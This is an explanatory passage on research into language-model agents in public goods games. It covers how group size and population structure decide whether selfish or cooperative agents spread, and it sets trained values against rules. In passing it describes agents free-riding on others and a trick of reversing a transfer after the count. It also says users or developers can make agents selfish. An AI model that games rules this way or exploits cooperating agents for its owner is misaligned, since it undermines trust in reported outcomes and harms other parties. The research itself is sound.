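Small groups protect cooperators because some groups, by chance, consist almost entirely of cooperators and do very well. In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to contribute. The multiplier was always 2, so each contributed token returned 0.5 tokens to its contributor in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

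Selection doesn't always favour the most selfish agents. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents in one group, the model that contributed least usually spread. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's habit of contributing an equal share won when the risk was 50 or 90 percent. A free rider always earns more than the others in its own group, but in a larger population it also has to compete with members of groups that reached the target.

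Supporters of trained values can point out that a rule covers only the behaviour its author foresaw, whereas concern for others also discourages unforeseen tricks, such as reversing a transfer after the count. An agent also keeps its trained values where there is no institution. The duty-based models give this argument limited support, since they followed their rule in games they hadn't trained on.

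Critics reply that this protection depends on every developer providing it. One selfish model can exploit the others, and a developer can produce such a model unintentionally, as Piche and colleagues did when they trained each agent on its own payoff. Owners also have a commercial reason to prefer agents that put their owners' interests first, since an agent that contributes to the group spends its owner's money.

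Whether selfish agents spread depends partly on how much choice users have. Willis and colleagues let every user make their agent selfish by changing the prompt. If the leading developers all trained their models to refuse that instruction, selfish agents would spread less easily. The researchers suggest testing whether such training would change their results. Even if it did, users could still fine-tune an open model to be selfish.
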